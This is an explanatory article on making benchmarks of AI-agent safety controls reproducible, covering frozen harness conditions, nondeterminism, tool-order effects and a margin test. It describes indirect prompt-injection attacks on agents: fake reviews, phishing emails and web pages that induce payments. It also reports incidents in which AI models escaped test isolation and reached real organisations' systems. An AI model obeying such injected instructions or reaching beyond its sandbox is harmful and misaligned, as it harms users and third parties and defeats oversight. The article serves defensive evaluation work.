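# Reproducible benchmarks for agent safety controls: frozen conditions, negative controls and what a pass can show

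## What does a benchmark of an agent safety control test?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as files, email or payments, over several steps. A mitigation, or safety control, is a measure a developer adds to an agent to prevent harmful actions. To test a mitigation, researchers run the agent with and without it through a set of situations in which the agent could do harm, and count how often harm follows. The situations, the program that runs them and the scoring rules make up a benchmark. Counting is fairly easy, but interpreting the count is harder because its meaning depends on details that a headline percentage leaves out.

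A chatbot answers a question in one pass, while an agent works in a loop. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides this loop into as many as eight stages, from reading the request to checking the result. The part that matters most for safety begins when the model writes a tool call, a structured request with the name of a function and its arguments (a payment function, say, with an account number and an amount). Ordinary software executes the call and returns the result to the model as text, and the model writes the next call. Harm happens when the software executes a call, because text recommending a payment to a fraudster does not itself move money. For the same reason, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, rates an assistant that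 only summarises web pages as low-risk and one that can process payments as a high-impact target.

### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

An agent can do harm because its user asks it to, because it makes a mistake, or because an attacker hides instructions in material it reads, such as an email, a web page or a product review. Most of the benchmarks discussed below concern the third case, called indirect prompt injection. The attack is possible because the model receives its user's request and the outside material as one stream of text, with no formal way to tell instructions from data. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks a health app for reviews of a dentist, and one of the reviews is an instruction to book an appointment. The attack succeeds if the agent books the appointment.

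Criminals already use the method. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* covers an invoice email, described by researchers at the security company Barracuda, with hidden text instructing the recipient's AI assistant to add a fake priority action to its summary. The action was to change the vendor's payment details, so that an employee would wire money to the attacker. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports a sandbox test by another security company, Zscaler, in which the agent had a tool to make cryptocurrency payments itself. A web page with hidden payment instructions got 4 of 26 language models to pay.

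Three public test sets come up repeatedly in research on such attacks. InjecAgent combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions into 1,054 cases, some aimed at direct harm such as a money transfer and the rest at stealing private data. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Its first version had 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, each pairing a user task with an attacker's goal. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers ten fields of work and has 400 attacker tools. It includes indirect injection as well as attacks on the user's prompt and the agent's memory.

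### Three places to put a mitigation

The easiest mitigation to add is an instruction in the prompt. Debenedetti and colleagues tried two versions. In one, they marked off all tool results with special symbols and told the model not to obey anything between them. In the other, they repeated the user's request after every tool call. Nothing enforces such instructions, so the model may follow the attacker instead.

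A guard model is a second model that checks what the agent reads or what it is about to do. One defence in AgentDojo runs a small classifier over every tool result and stops the agent when it detects an injection, though its false alarms make the agent much less useful. The guard in *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, receives the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and the proposed action, and labels the action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. Only allowed actions go ahead. When an action is rejected, the agent gets a short explanation and proposes another.

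The third kind is a deterministic rule, ordinary code that runs between the model's call and the tool and returns the same result for the same call in the same state. Normal software testing can cover part of its behavior. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026), which checks proposed actions against formal security conditions, uses a few constructed cases to show how the mechanism behaves and does not measure security statistically. That seems a fair choice for testing the mechanism alone, but it doesn't show how often an agent triggers the rule, what the agent does after a refusal, or whether the rule covers the calls that matter.

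The last of these is a difficulty, as AgentDojo's "tool filter" illustrates. The model picks the tools that the user's task requires before it reads any untrusted material, and the rest become unavailable. This cut successful attacks to 7.5% of cases, largely because many user tasks only need to read data while the attacker needs to send something. But in 17% of the cases, the tools for the task were also enough for the attack. An agent that pays bills is in that position because it needs the payment tool to do its job, so a rule to protect it has to check where the money is going.

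### One run, from starting state to verdict

A scenario is one test situation, with a task, a starting state, tools, pass criteria and sometimes a planted attack. A run is one execution of a scenario. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a scenario a task and a run a trial. Testers usually run each scenario several times because a model's output varies, but running 40 scenarios five times each still covers only 40 situations.

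In one case from AgentDojo's banking suite, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while the attacker's goal is to have as much money as possible sent to the attacker's account. The harness is the program that sets up each test, runs the agent, connects its tools and records what happens. It first loads a starting state of dummy accounts, transactions and files, and writes the attack text into a placeholder where outside material would plausibly appear. Then it gives the model the user's request and descriptions of the tools. The model calls tools to get the data it needs, and the attack text comes back inside a tool result. The model's next calls determine the outcome. When the agent has finished, one piece of code checks the bank's final state to see whether the agent did the user's task, and another checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

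Debenedetti and colleagues had good reason to use code here rather than another language model as the judge, because an injection strong enough to hijack the agent might also hijack the judge. The check should also look at the final state rather than the agent's closing message, which can be wrong. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent reports a booking, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

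The scorer gives each run a verdict of passed, failed or inconclusive. A run is inconclusive when it measured nothing, for instance because the server rejected the request. Bounite and Iklassov (2026) argue in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* that such runs should be kept separate from failed attacks. Zhan and colleagues similarly exclude malformed outputs from their main figure.

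The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack cases in which the attacker's goal was reached. Benchmarks define it in roughly the same way but count different events as success. In AgentDojo, the state of the environment must reflect the attacker's goal. In ASB, the agent has to call the attacker's tool. InjecAgent starts after the agent has received the poisoned text, and a direct-harm attack succeeds if the agent's next step is the harmful call. A percentage from one benchmark therefore does not apply to another.

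A low ASR can also mean that the agent is weak overall. Of the models that Debenedetti and colleagues tested without added defences, Command R+ had the lowest ASR, about 1%, but solved only a quarter of the user tasks when not under attack. GPT-4o solved 69% and had an ASR of 48%. Weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's task even when they try to follow the injected instructions. A test of a mitigation therefore needs to measure whether the agent still completes the user's tasks. *StepGuard* (2026), for example, places a guard model before tool execution in AgentDojo and measures task success alongside ASR.

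### Whose score is it?

A single measurement, such as an ASR of 5%, describes the whole system of model, mitigation and harness, because no part of it ran alone. Anthropic makes this point about agents in general, and distinguishes the software that lets a model act as an agent from the software that runs the test; "harness" here covers both. A safe part also does not guarantee a safe system. Shahriar and colleagues conclude from their survey that a model's safety training does not reliably carry over once the model has tools, memory and autonomy.

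To test one part of an agent system, a benchmark has to vary that part and hold the others fixed. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models on the same four AgentDojo suites, so its results can be compared across models. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compares guardrails by plugging each into the same agent, and also counts the safe instructions that each one wrongly intercepts. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) runs each model in three agent frameworks with the same system prompt, tools and user query, which shows the effect of the framework. Each comparison holds only for the parts that stayed fixed, so a guardrail that does well on one agent may do badly on another.

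InjecAgent reports a comparison that is harder to interpret. GPT-4 had an ASR of 24% when it used tools by following instructions in its prompt, and 7% in a version fine-tuned for tool use. Fine-tuning may explain the lower rate, but the two agents also differed in their prompt and output format, and we can't tell from these figures how much each difference contributed.

OSGuard shows the difference between testing a mitigation and testing a system with the mitigation in it. On the prepared benchmark items, the guard labels one action at a time and is scored on whether each label is right. During a full task, the same guard sends feedback to the agent, which tries again from the same state. The result then depends on how well the agent uses the feedback, so a guard with accurate labels could still leave the agent stuck.

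### A gate and a rate

Because some failures matter more than others, a benchmark can include a hard gate, which an agent fails after a single violation, whatever its other scores. The scenario pass rate is the share of scenarios in which the agent meets all the criteria, and it should be reported with the rule for combining repeated runs. An agent could pass 99 of 100 scenarios and still fail the gate because it emptied an account in the remaining one. It is also possible for an agent to meet the gate while being nearly useless.

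*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2026) applies a gate of this kind within each task. Its 375 web tasks come with policies, such as asking for confirmation before deleting a record, and a completed task earns credit only if the agent broke none of them. Three agents completed 24.3% of tasks on average but only 15.0% without a violation, so the agents broke a policy in more than a third of the tasks they completed. A hard gate over the whole benchmark would stop the release of an agent that broke a critical rule once, but a success rate like this would not.

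### The invoice agent

This example and its numbers are invented. A company uses an agent to read and pay incoming invoices. The benchmark has 40 attack scenarios, each with an invoice and a planted instruction to send money to an unapproved account. The mitigation is a deterministic rule. Before any payment goes out, code compares the account number with a list of approved accounts and refuses the call if it finds no match.

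The harness runs every scenario five times in each of two arms, one with the rule and one without it. The arm without the rule is a simple negative control, a condition in which the supposed cause of the protection is absent. A scenario passes only if all five runs handle the invoice correctly, meaning that the supplier gets its money and nobody else does. The one hard gate is that no run may pay an unapproved account.

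| Result of the scenario (invented example) | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 28 | 36 |
| Failed: agent paid an unapproved account | 9 | 0 |
| Failed: agent left the task unfinished | 3 | 3 |
| Failed: rule blocked a legitimate payment | 0 | 1 |
| All scenarios | 40 | 40 |

With the rule, the scenario pass rate rises from 70% to 90%. Nine scenarios that failed without it now pass, and one that passed now fails because the rule doesn't recognize an approved account number. The invoice gives the number with spaces, and the list has it without them. The three unfinished tasks remain unfinished, as expected, because a rule that refuses payments cannot help an agent that never attempts one. The agent meets the hard gate only with the rule.

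If a scenario counts as a successful attack when at least one of its five runs paid the attacker, the ASR falls from 9 in 40 (22.5%) without the rule to zero with it. Counted by runs, the figure without the rule could be anywhere from 9 to 45 in 200, because the table doesn't give the exact number. The ASR leaves out the 4 invoices in 40 that still go wrong with the rule, including one failure that the rule itself caused, so on its own it would make the rule look perfect.

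A company that saw this table would probably want to switch the rule on. Before relying on the numbers, it would need to know whether another team running the same test would get 36 and 28 again, and whether the rule caused the nine scenarios to pass or something else differed between the two arms. It would also need to know how far the results from 40 prepared invoices apply to real use, where senders can change their attacks once they find out about the list.

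## What must be frozen for a result to be reproducible?

The company in the invented invoice-agent example above wants to know whether another team would also get 36 passes with the payment rule and 28 without it. The answer depends on what the other team repeats. It could rescore the stored traces, which record every message and tool call in the 400 runs. It could also run the agent again from the same files, or write 40 new invoices and test the rule on those.

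Rescoring the traces should give exactly 36 and 28. Any other result points to a mistake in the scorer or the arithmetic, or to a judge model that gives different answers on the same input. In *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) test a rule-based check on changes to an agent's plan. To allow this kind of check on their own results, they supply one command that reruns their deterministic cases, validates the stored records of the rest, and fails if a generated number in the paper differs from the results. But rescoring can't show what an agent would do on a second run, and it can't cover anything the harness did not store. Traces that hold only the agent's messages, for example, don't show whether money left the account.

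A rerun from the same files produces new traces, which show whether the first result depended on luck or on a setting the first team didn't record. The second team might get 35 and 29 and reasonably call the result confirmed. But the rerun would also repeat every mistake in the files, so if the scorer fails to detect one way of paying the attacker, both teams will miss it.

Testing whether the rule protects the agent on invoices other than these 40 requires new scenarios that differ in more than wording. Zhu and Wang wrote 48 workflow templates and found 25 distinct structures after removing the names of tasks, resources and states. They report both numbers and do not count the variants as independent replications. By the same reasoning, 40 invoices that differ only in the supplier's name would be close to a single scenario.

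### Twelve conditions that can change a verdict

A frozen condition is anything that can affect a verdict and that the testers fix and record before the reported runs. Another team needs all the frozen conditions to repeat the runs. The table gives an invented example of how each one could change a verdict for the invoice agent.

| Condition | How a change could alter a verdict (invented examples) |
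|---|---|
| Scenarios and starting state | A supplier is missing from the approved list, so the rule blocks a legitimate payment |
| Tool definitions | The payment tool's description now asks for account numbers without spaces, and the one false refusal disappears |
| Prompts | A new sentence about suspicious account changes stops some attacks without the rule |
| Harness code | The harness shortens long emails and cuts off the planted instruction |
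| Model version | A newer model ignores an instruction that the older one followed |
| Decoding settings | A higher temperature makes one run in five go wrong, which fails the scenario |
| Mitigation version | An update strips spaces from account numbers before the comparison |
| Scorer and judge model | A scorer that reads the agent's closing message passes a run in which nobody got paid |
| Time and call limits | After a refusal the agent needs three more calls to pay the supplier, and the limit allows two |
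| Retry rules | The harness repeats runs that time out and keeps the second result |
| Exclusions | The testers drop an unreadable invoice from one arm only |
| Analysis | A scenario passes with four correct runs out of five |

Retries can change a result substantially. Suppose the agent handles an invoice correctly in 90% of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that five runs are all correct is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If the harness repeats each failed run once and keeps the better result, the chance of a correct run rises to 99% and the chance of five correct runs rises to 95%. A retry rule should therefore cover only faults outside the agent, such as a server error.

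Exclusions raise a similar problem, because a team must decide how to handle runs that produce no usable answer. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, measured how much scores for tool calls vary on 150 fixed test items. Their rule was to drop an item from every run if they could not recover one of its runs, so that all comparisons used the same items. They dropped none. They counted malformed tool calls as wrong answers, whereas InjecAgent leaves malformed outputs out of its main figure. Either choice can be defended, but a team that chooses after seeing the results can pick the one that makes its mitigation look better.

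The exact version of the mitigation must be frozen, because a paper can prove a guarantee for one version and measure another. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a control that checks each tool call immediately before it runs. In the configuration with the proven guarantee, the final action must preserve a cut between untrusted or secret data and unsafe effects. The configuration used in the experiments can restore some calls that this part of the control blocked, and can repair a call without certifying the final version again. All the attack success rates come from the second configuration. The paper says this openly, but a reader who remembers only the name PACE could still credit the tested system with the guarantee.

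### One model, two harnesses, 62.7% and 99.9%

The clearest recent case of a harness changing a score is on ARC-AGI-3, a capability test made up of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Its score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports that GPT-6 Astra's best score in September 2026 was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

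In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can keep using its earlier work. The two best scores also came from different reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts. At the same "max" setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, so nearly all of the gap remains.

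| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

Reasoning effort matters a lot in the left column and hardly at all in the right one, so someone studying its effect on this benchmark would reach opposite conclusions with the two harnesses. The effect of a mitigation could also depend on the harness, which is a reason to record the harness even when both arms share it.

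OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives more detail on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI sells the interface with these settings and recommends it in the same post, though ARC Prize's own later results are consistent with this result. Because OpenAI changed both settings together, the increase doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI also set the limit at 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters, a difference it considers small.

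Comparisons between models can mislead when reports omit the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% circulated alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, including in the outlet's own coverage, although the two scores came from different harnesses. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize now publishes and labels results from both harnesses, since one compares models through the same minimal interface and the other measures a model with the features its provider designed for it.

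The harness settings used to test a safety control should fit the claim. A company that wants to know how safe its own agent is should test with the settings it deploys. A harness that drops old messages might make an agent look safer than it is, because a planted instruction can disappear before the agent acts on it.

### Hashes, images and a manifest

A cryptographic hash identifies a file's contents, which a file name cannot do because somebody can edit the file and keep the name. The hash is a short string computed from the contents, and in practice any edit produces a different string. Chen and colleagues sorted the identifiers of their 150 test items and hashed the list before any reported run, so nobody could later replace an inconvenient item unnoticed. A hash can also commit a team to text that it keeps private. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David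 and Gervais, 2026) gives the hash of a jailbreak-style prompt but not its wording. A benchmark team could do the same with attack scenarios that it doesn't want developers to train on.

A matching hash shows that a file has not changed, but the file may still be wrong. Someone who can replace both the file and the published hash can defeat the check. Zhu and Wang tested their checker by altering the meaning of stored records and recomputing the outer hashes to match. The checker rejected all 1,631 altered records because it checks the records' contents as well as their hashes.

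Software must be frozen too. A container image packages a program with its libraries and system files, so that another team can run the same environment on a different machine. Teams should refer to the image by its hash, because a label such as "latest" can later point to a different image. *ZitPit* (Taylor, Brousseau and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that controls which outside software a coding agent may run, cites a frozen snapshot of its benchmark results for this reason. Its benchmark harness also does not generate a report if the software it fetches differs from the expected version.

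A team can fix the model more firmly when it runs the model itself. David and Gervais ran open-weight models on their own machines, and for every run they recorded the hash of the model file, the tokenizer, the chat template (the format that marks who wrote what), the numerical precision and the generation settings. Anyone with a copy of the file can check its hash to confirm that it is the same model. Teams using a hosted model have no file to hash. Chen and colleagues logged the model name they requested and the name the provider returned with every call, and their program aborted the experiment if the returned name changed. This protects the study while it runs, but the provider can still withdraw or replace the model afterwards, so a later team may be unable to run the same model.

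A manifest gathers all this in one file. A short one for the invoice agent could look like this (all values are invented, and the hashes are shortened):

```
frozen:      14 September 2026, before the first reported run
scenarios:   40 files; hash of the sorted list 9c41...
state:       inbox and dummy accounts; hash e07b...
tools:       tools.json; hash 21fa...
prompts:     system.txt and task.txt; hash b3d8...
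harness:     commit 5d2e8a1; container image 77c0...
model:       example-model-2026-08-01
             abort if any reply names another model
decoding:    temperature 0; at most 4,000 output tokens per call
mitigation:  arm A: none
             arm B: payment rule 1.0 and approved list; hash 4be6...
scorer:      check_state.py 1.0; hash d915...; no judge model
limits:      30 tool calls and 10 minutes per run
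retries:     server errors only; at most 3; reset the state each time
exclusions:  if a run stays inconclusive, drop the scenario in both arms
analysis:    pass = 5 of 5 runs correct
             gate = no payment to an unapproved account in any run,
             including dropped and repeated runs
isolation:   only the model's server is reachable; probe every batch
```

Without the last part of the gate, a server error just after a payment to the attacker would make the harness repeat the run and omit the violation from the results.

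### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same output

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the one with the highest score. Even then, the same input often gives different outputs. *Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Lu, 2025) cites an experiment in which the AI company Thinking Machines sent the same input to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different outputs. The most common one appeared only 78 times.

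This happens because computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of the additions affects the sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

A model adds up long lists of numbers at every step, and the order depends on the batch size, which the tester can't see. A batch is a group of requests from several users that a server processes together to save time, and its size changes with traffic. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that kernels, small programs for operations such as matrix multiplication, split up their sums differently at different batch sizes. A server may also switch between kernels. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how kernels for large batches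 mostly divide the work between requests, while those for small batches divide it within a request to keep the processor busy.

The resulting differences are tiny and usually don't change the output. But when two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can decide which one the software picks. Later tokens depend on that choice, so the rest of the text may differ, and an agent may call a different tool.

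Changing server load is the main reason a model can give different outputs for the same input, on ordinary processors as well as graphics chips. A popular earlier explanation was that additions on parallel hardware can finish in an unpredictable order, but Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines as saying that a typical pass through a model usually contains no such additions.

Thinking Machines' remedy was a set of batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, the company ran the small model Qwen3-8B deterministically on vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. LMSYS added the method to a similar program, SGLang, in September 2025. vLLM now has its own version, which its documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, still labelled a beta in June 2026. So a team that runs an open model itself can now remove this source of variation in at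 least some serving software, but a team that calls a commercial service usually can't, because the provider chooses the kernels and the batches.

A provider may also change its servers without changing the model's name. Some providers return a "system fingerprint" with each reply, a code identifying the configuration that produced it. Chen and colleagues saw 11 different fingerprints for one hosted model and 8 for another in one study. They recorded the fingerprints and continued when one changed. That looks right in hindsight, because results varied about as much within one fingerprint as between two.

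The environment can behave differently on a second run even when no model is involved. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) reran the commands from 94 recorded runs of a coding agent, in the same order and with a fresh container for each run. They compared the output and the changed files at every step, after masking timestamps, temporary paths and similar details. In 24 runs the results did not match, for example because commands printed random tokens or listed items in an order that varied. The invoice agent's tools could cause similar mismatches if they stamped each payment with the current date or a random reference number, so the harness should fix the clock and the random seed as part of the starting state.

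Verdicts may vary less than text, since two differently worded replies can lead to the same correct payment. At temperature 0, Chen and colleagues saw only a few percent of their items ever change verdict, though each item needed only tool calls and no long chain of steps. Not every benchmark should use temperature 0. If the deployed agent samples at 0.7, the benchmark should too, with recorded seeds and enough runs to show the spread.

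### Tune first, then freeze, then run once

Every benchmark needs some trial and error. Prompts contain mistakes, scorers reject correct answers, and mitigations block things they shouldn't. Testers should find these problems on development scenarios, which they can run as often as they like, and keep a separate set for the reported result. Once the development scenarios work, the testers freeze the manifest and run the reported set once, with all the planned repeats.

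The invoice agent shows why the separation matters. On the reported set, the rule refused a legitimate payment because the account number contained spaces. Fixing this takes one line of code, and the new version, 1.1, would presumably pass 37 of the 40 scenarios. But the developers would have written that line in response to a scenario in the set, so the new score would partly reflect their knowledge of the test results. They should report 36 for version 1.0 and test version 1.1 on new invoices.

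David and Gervais found a problem with their test harness during pilot runs. They were comparing safety-trained models with derivatives modified to refuse less, both working as agents on security tasks. The harness accepted tool calls only in one strict format, and several of the safety-trained models failed mostly because of the format. In a full study, those failures could have been mistaken for an effect of safety training. For all the full runs, they used a more forgiving harness that repaired two common errors and redirected repeated file listings. They also did 200 runs with the strict version to measure how much the change mattered, and marked in each saved trace which version had produced it.

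Some things may still change after the set has been run once. If the scorer turns out to have a bug, the team should fix it, rescore every trace in both arms and publish both results. Shen and colleagues list the decisions they made during their study. They raised the maximum number of failed runs per task from two to three before selecting any, and they added a judge model after a first look at six runs. The first change looks harmless, and readers can decide how much to worry about the second because the paper discloses it instead of presenting the final design as the original plan.

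### Criteria that come before the claims

A team can also decide in advance how good a measurement must be before drawing conclusions from it. Shen and colleagues wanted to find the step at which a failed coding run became hopeless by restarting the agent from many points in the run. This works only if they can rebuild the agent's situation at each point, so they required at least 70% of the selected runs to replay exactly, and 47 of 64 (73%) did.

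| Check by Shen and colleagues | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Selected runs that replay exactly | at least 70% | 73% |
| Repeat evaluations that disagree | evaluate twice if above 3% | 0 of 46 |
| Median gap between two measurements of the same point | at most 0.2 | 0.00 |
| Restarted runs that exhaust their step budget | under 35% | 31% |
| Runs with a confirmed turning point | at least 60% | 47 of 47 |

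Two of the results clear their thresholds by only three or four percentage points, so it matters that Shen and colleagues set the thresholds before they had the data. A dated and hashed copy of the plan, stored with somebody else, would be the best evidence of that. The criteria also affected how they reported a second, weaker agent, which exhausted its budget in 58% of the restarted runs. They kept that agent's results on one question as a replication and moved the results most affected by the budget to an appendix.

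The 24 mismatched runs still matter even though the replay criterion was met. Shen and colleagues dropped those they had selected and replaced them with similar runs where they could, because restarting from a different state would have measured something else. Their conclusions therefore cover only runs that replay, and the share that did ranged from 60% to 90% between groups of runs. A safety benchmark that dropped scenarios that don't replay could lose those in which the agent misbehaves.

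Zhu and Wang froze more. Before the final run of a study on how their control behaves near its size limits, they fixed the expected decision and reason for each of 129 cases, the order of the cases, the code hashes and the analysis rules. Their main evaluation also had gates, which required every unsafe case to end without a forbidden state, every harmless case to finish, and a separately written checker to agree on every record. Unlike a replay threshold, these gates require the mitigation to succeed. That is normal for a test of whether code meets its specification, which is how Zhu and Wang present their cases. In a benchmark meant to measure how well a mitigation works, it would mean that only successes were published. For the invoice agent, sensible criteria would be that at least 95% of runs are conclusive and that rescoring gives identical verdicts. Requiring the rule to stop every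 attack is a standard for releasing the agent, and the result should be published whether or not the agent meets it.

### Isolation has to be checked

A manifest can state that an agent has no internet access when it does. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. The company blamed a "configuration error" that had given the models internet access (bne IntelliNews, *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*, 2026). The models were each given a capture-the-flag exercise, a contest task set in a practice system, and told that the environment was simulated and had no internet access (Tarre, *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, 2026). An outside partner, Irregular, supplied the environment (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s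 Claude breached three companies during security tests*, 2026).

Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates the earliest of Anthropic's three incidents to April and the start of the review to 23 July. The company had found all three by the next day, but the first had gone unnoticed for about three months.

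The harm to the three organisations matters most, but the error also undermines the measurements. The models acted in an environment that differed from its description, so another team that built the described environment would not get the same runs. Spot checks would probably have missed the problem, because the incidents occurred in only 6 of the 141,006 runs under review. A random sample of 1,000 traces would have had roughly a 4% chance of including any of them.

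David and Gervais ran their agents with the network switched off, except for fixed local copies, and Shen and colleagues also switched it off. A harness can check this setting with a simple test. Before each batch of runs, a script inside the container tries to reach a harmless address that the testers own, and the batch stops if the connection succeeds. To catch connections made later in the run, the harness also needs a log of outgoing connections, kept outside the container so that the agent can't alter it. The invoice benchmark needs one more test, in which the agent's own payment tool sends one cent to an account that the company owns. The testers then confirm that the payment shows up in the dummy bank and that the real balance hasn't changed.

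## Can a repeatable result still be an accident of the setup?

Freezing the conditions makes a test repeatable, but the result may still depend on which values were frozen. Bounite and Iklassov ran a small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B, twice on the same case from ASB. The agent plays a psychological counsellor with two harmless tools, and the attack offers it a third, called DiagnosisManipulation. The attack failed in one run and succeeded in the other, although the task, tools, injected instruction, model and server were the same. The only difference was the hash seed, a random number that Python picks each time it starts.

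This was one of 59 cases, out of 400, whose verdict differed between the two seeds. With either seed fixed, the agent produced the same 400 verdicts every time, so a team that checked only whether its results repeated would have found nothing wrong. The manifest for the invoice agent above doesn't record a hash seed either.

Bounite and Iklassov call such details content-free state, meaning anything in a run that the claim does not mention and that carries no information about the agent, the attack or the mitigation. What counts depends on the claim. If a company always lists its payment tool first, that order is part of any claim about the company's agent. A claim about "an agent with these three tools" covers every order, so the order should not affect the verdict. Bounite and Iklassov require that content-free state not influence any verdict, a property they call decision noninterference.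 On a server that always returns the same output for the same input, a single verdict that changes when only content-free state changes violates this requirement.

### From a random number to a verdict

ASB's harness puts the names of the agent's tools and the attacker's tool into a Python set, which has no fixed order, and then turns the set into a list for the model. The order of the list depends on a hash seed, which Python picks at random for each new process unless the seed is set in advance. ASB leaves it unset, so every new process may list the tools in a different order.

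The evidence is strong that tool order explains all the verdict changes between seeds. Bounite and Iklassov made 20,770 comparisons, each running one case under two seeds. In 5,439 of them, both seeds gave the same tool order, and the verdict never changed. All 1,313 changed verdicts were among the other 15,331, where the order differed. As a negative control, they used InjecAgent, which lists its tools in a fixed order, and a new seed changed none of 397 verdicts.

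Across seven open-weight models, changing the seed altered up to 17% of a model's verdicts, but no model's ASR moved by more than 5 percentage points because most of the changes cancelled out. For Gemma-3-27B, 7% of verdicts changed between two seeds, yet the ASR was 8.2% with both. Someone who reran the benchmark and compared only the ASRs would have thought the result was stable.

### Why sorting the tools is no cure

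Sorting the tools by name makes their order the same in every run, but in ASB it also always puts the attacker's tool first. All 400 attacker tools have names that start with a capital letter, such as DiagnosisManipulation, while the 20 harmless tools have lower-case names with underscores, and standard sorting puts capital letters before lower-case ones. Reverse sorting always puts the attacker's tool last.

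| Model | Verdicts changed between two seeds (average) | Range of ASR across seeds | ASR, tools sorted | ASR, tools reverse-sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.2% | 5.0 points | 48.2% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.0% | 1.8 points | 25.2% | 18.8% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 5.1% | 2.5 points | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.5% | 1.8 points | 62.8% | 60.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 6.0% | 2.5 points | 10.0% | 8.2% |
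| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.5% | 1.5 points | 20.5% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.3% | 1.5 points | 9.0% | 11.0% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, 193 of 400 attacks succeeded with the sorted tool list and 118 with the reversed one. Earlier research found that some models favour the first tool listed, which would explain why more attacks succeeded with the sorted list. The order also changes how models compare. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B are 0.4 points apart with reversed lists and about 12.6 points apart with sorted ones, so a ranking of the two would mostly reflect how the harness orders the tools.

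The appropriate attack success rate (ASR) depends on whether an attacker can choose where its tool appears. If it can, the worst case of 48.2% is the relevant figure for Llama-3.1-8B. If the position is a matter of chance, the average over random positions, 38.1%, is more appropriate.

### The margin test

Whether a mitigation's measured effect could be an accident of the order depends on how many verdicts the order can change. Bounite and Iklassov's procedure for answering this is called TARE, for Testing Attribution of Reported Effects. It starts from the influence of a change in state, which is the share of cases whose verdict differs between two runs:

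I = (cases with a changed verdict) / (all cases compared)

The analysis includes only cases with a conclusive verdict in every run. The floor is the influence measured between two runs with the same state. It is zero on a deterministic server, and on other servers it shows how much the results change from rerunning alone.

Let Δ be the ASR with the mitigation minus the ASR without it, and let Δ′ be the same difference after a change of state. If the change has influence I₁ on the arm with the mitigation and I₀ on the arm without it, then

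|Δ − Δ′| ≤ I₁ + I₀

With n cases, one changed verdict moves an ASR by 1/n. The ASR with the mitigation can therefore move by at most I₁, and the ASR without it by at most I₀, so their difference can move by at most I₁ + I₀. It moves by that much only if every changed verdict moves the difference in the same direction.

The margin test uses this sum as its margin. The testers fix two states in advance or draw them at random, then run both arms in each. They attribute the effect to the mitigation only if it is larger than the margin in both states. Such an effect keeps its sign in any state that changes no more verdicts than the measured change did, even if every changed verdict reduces the effect.

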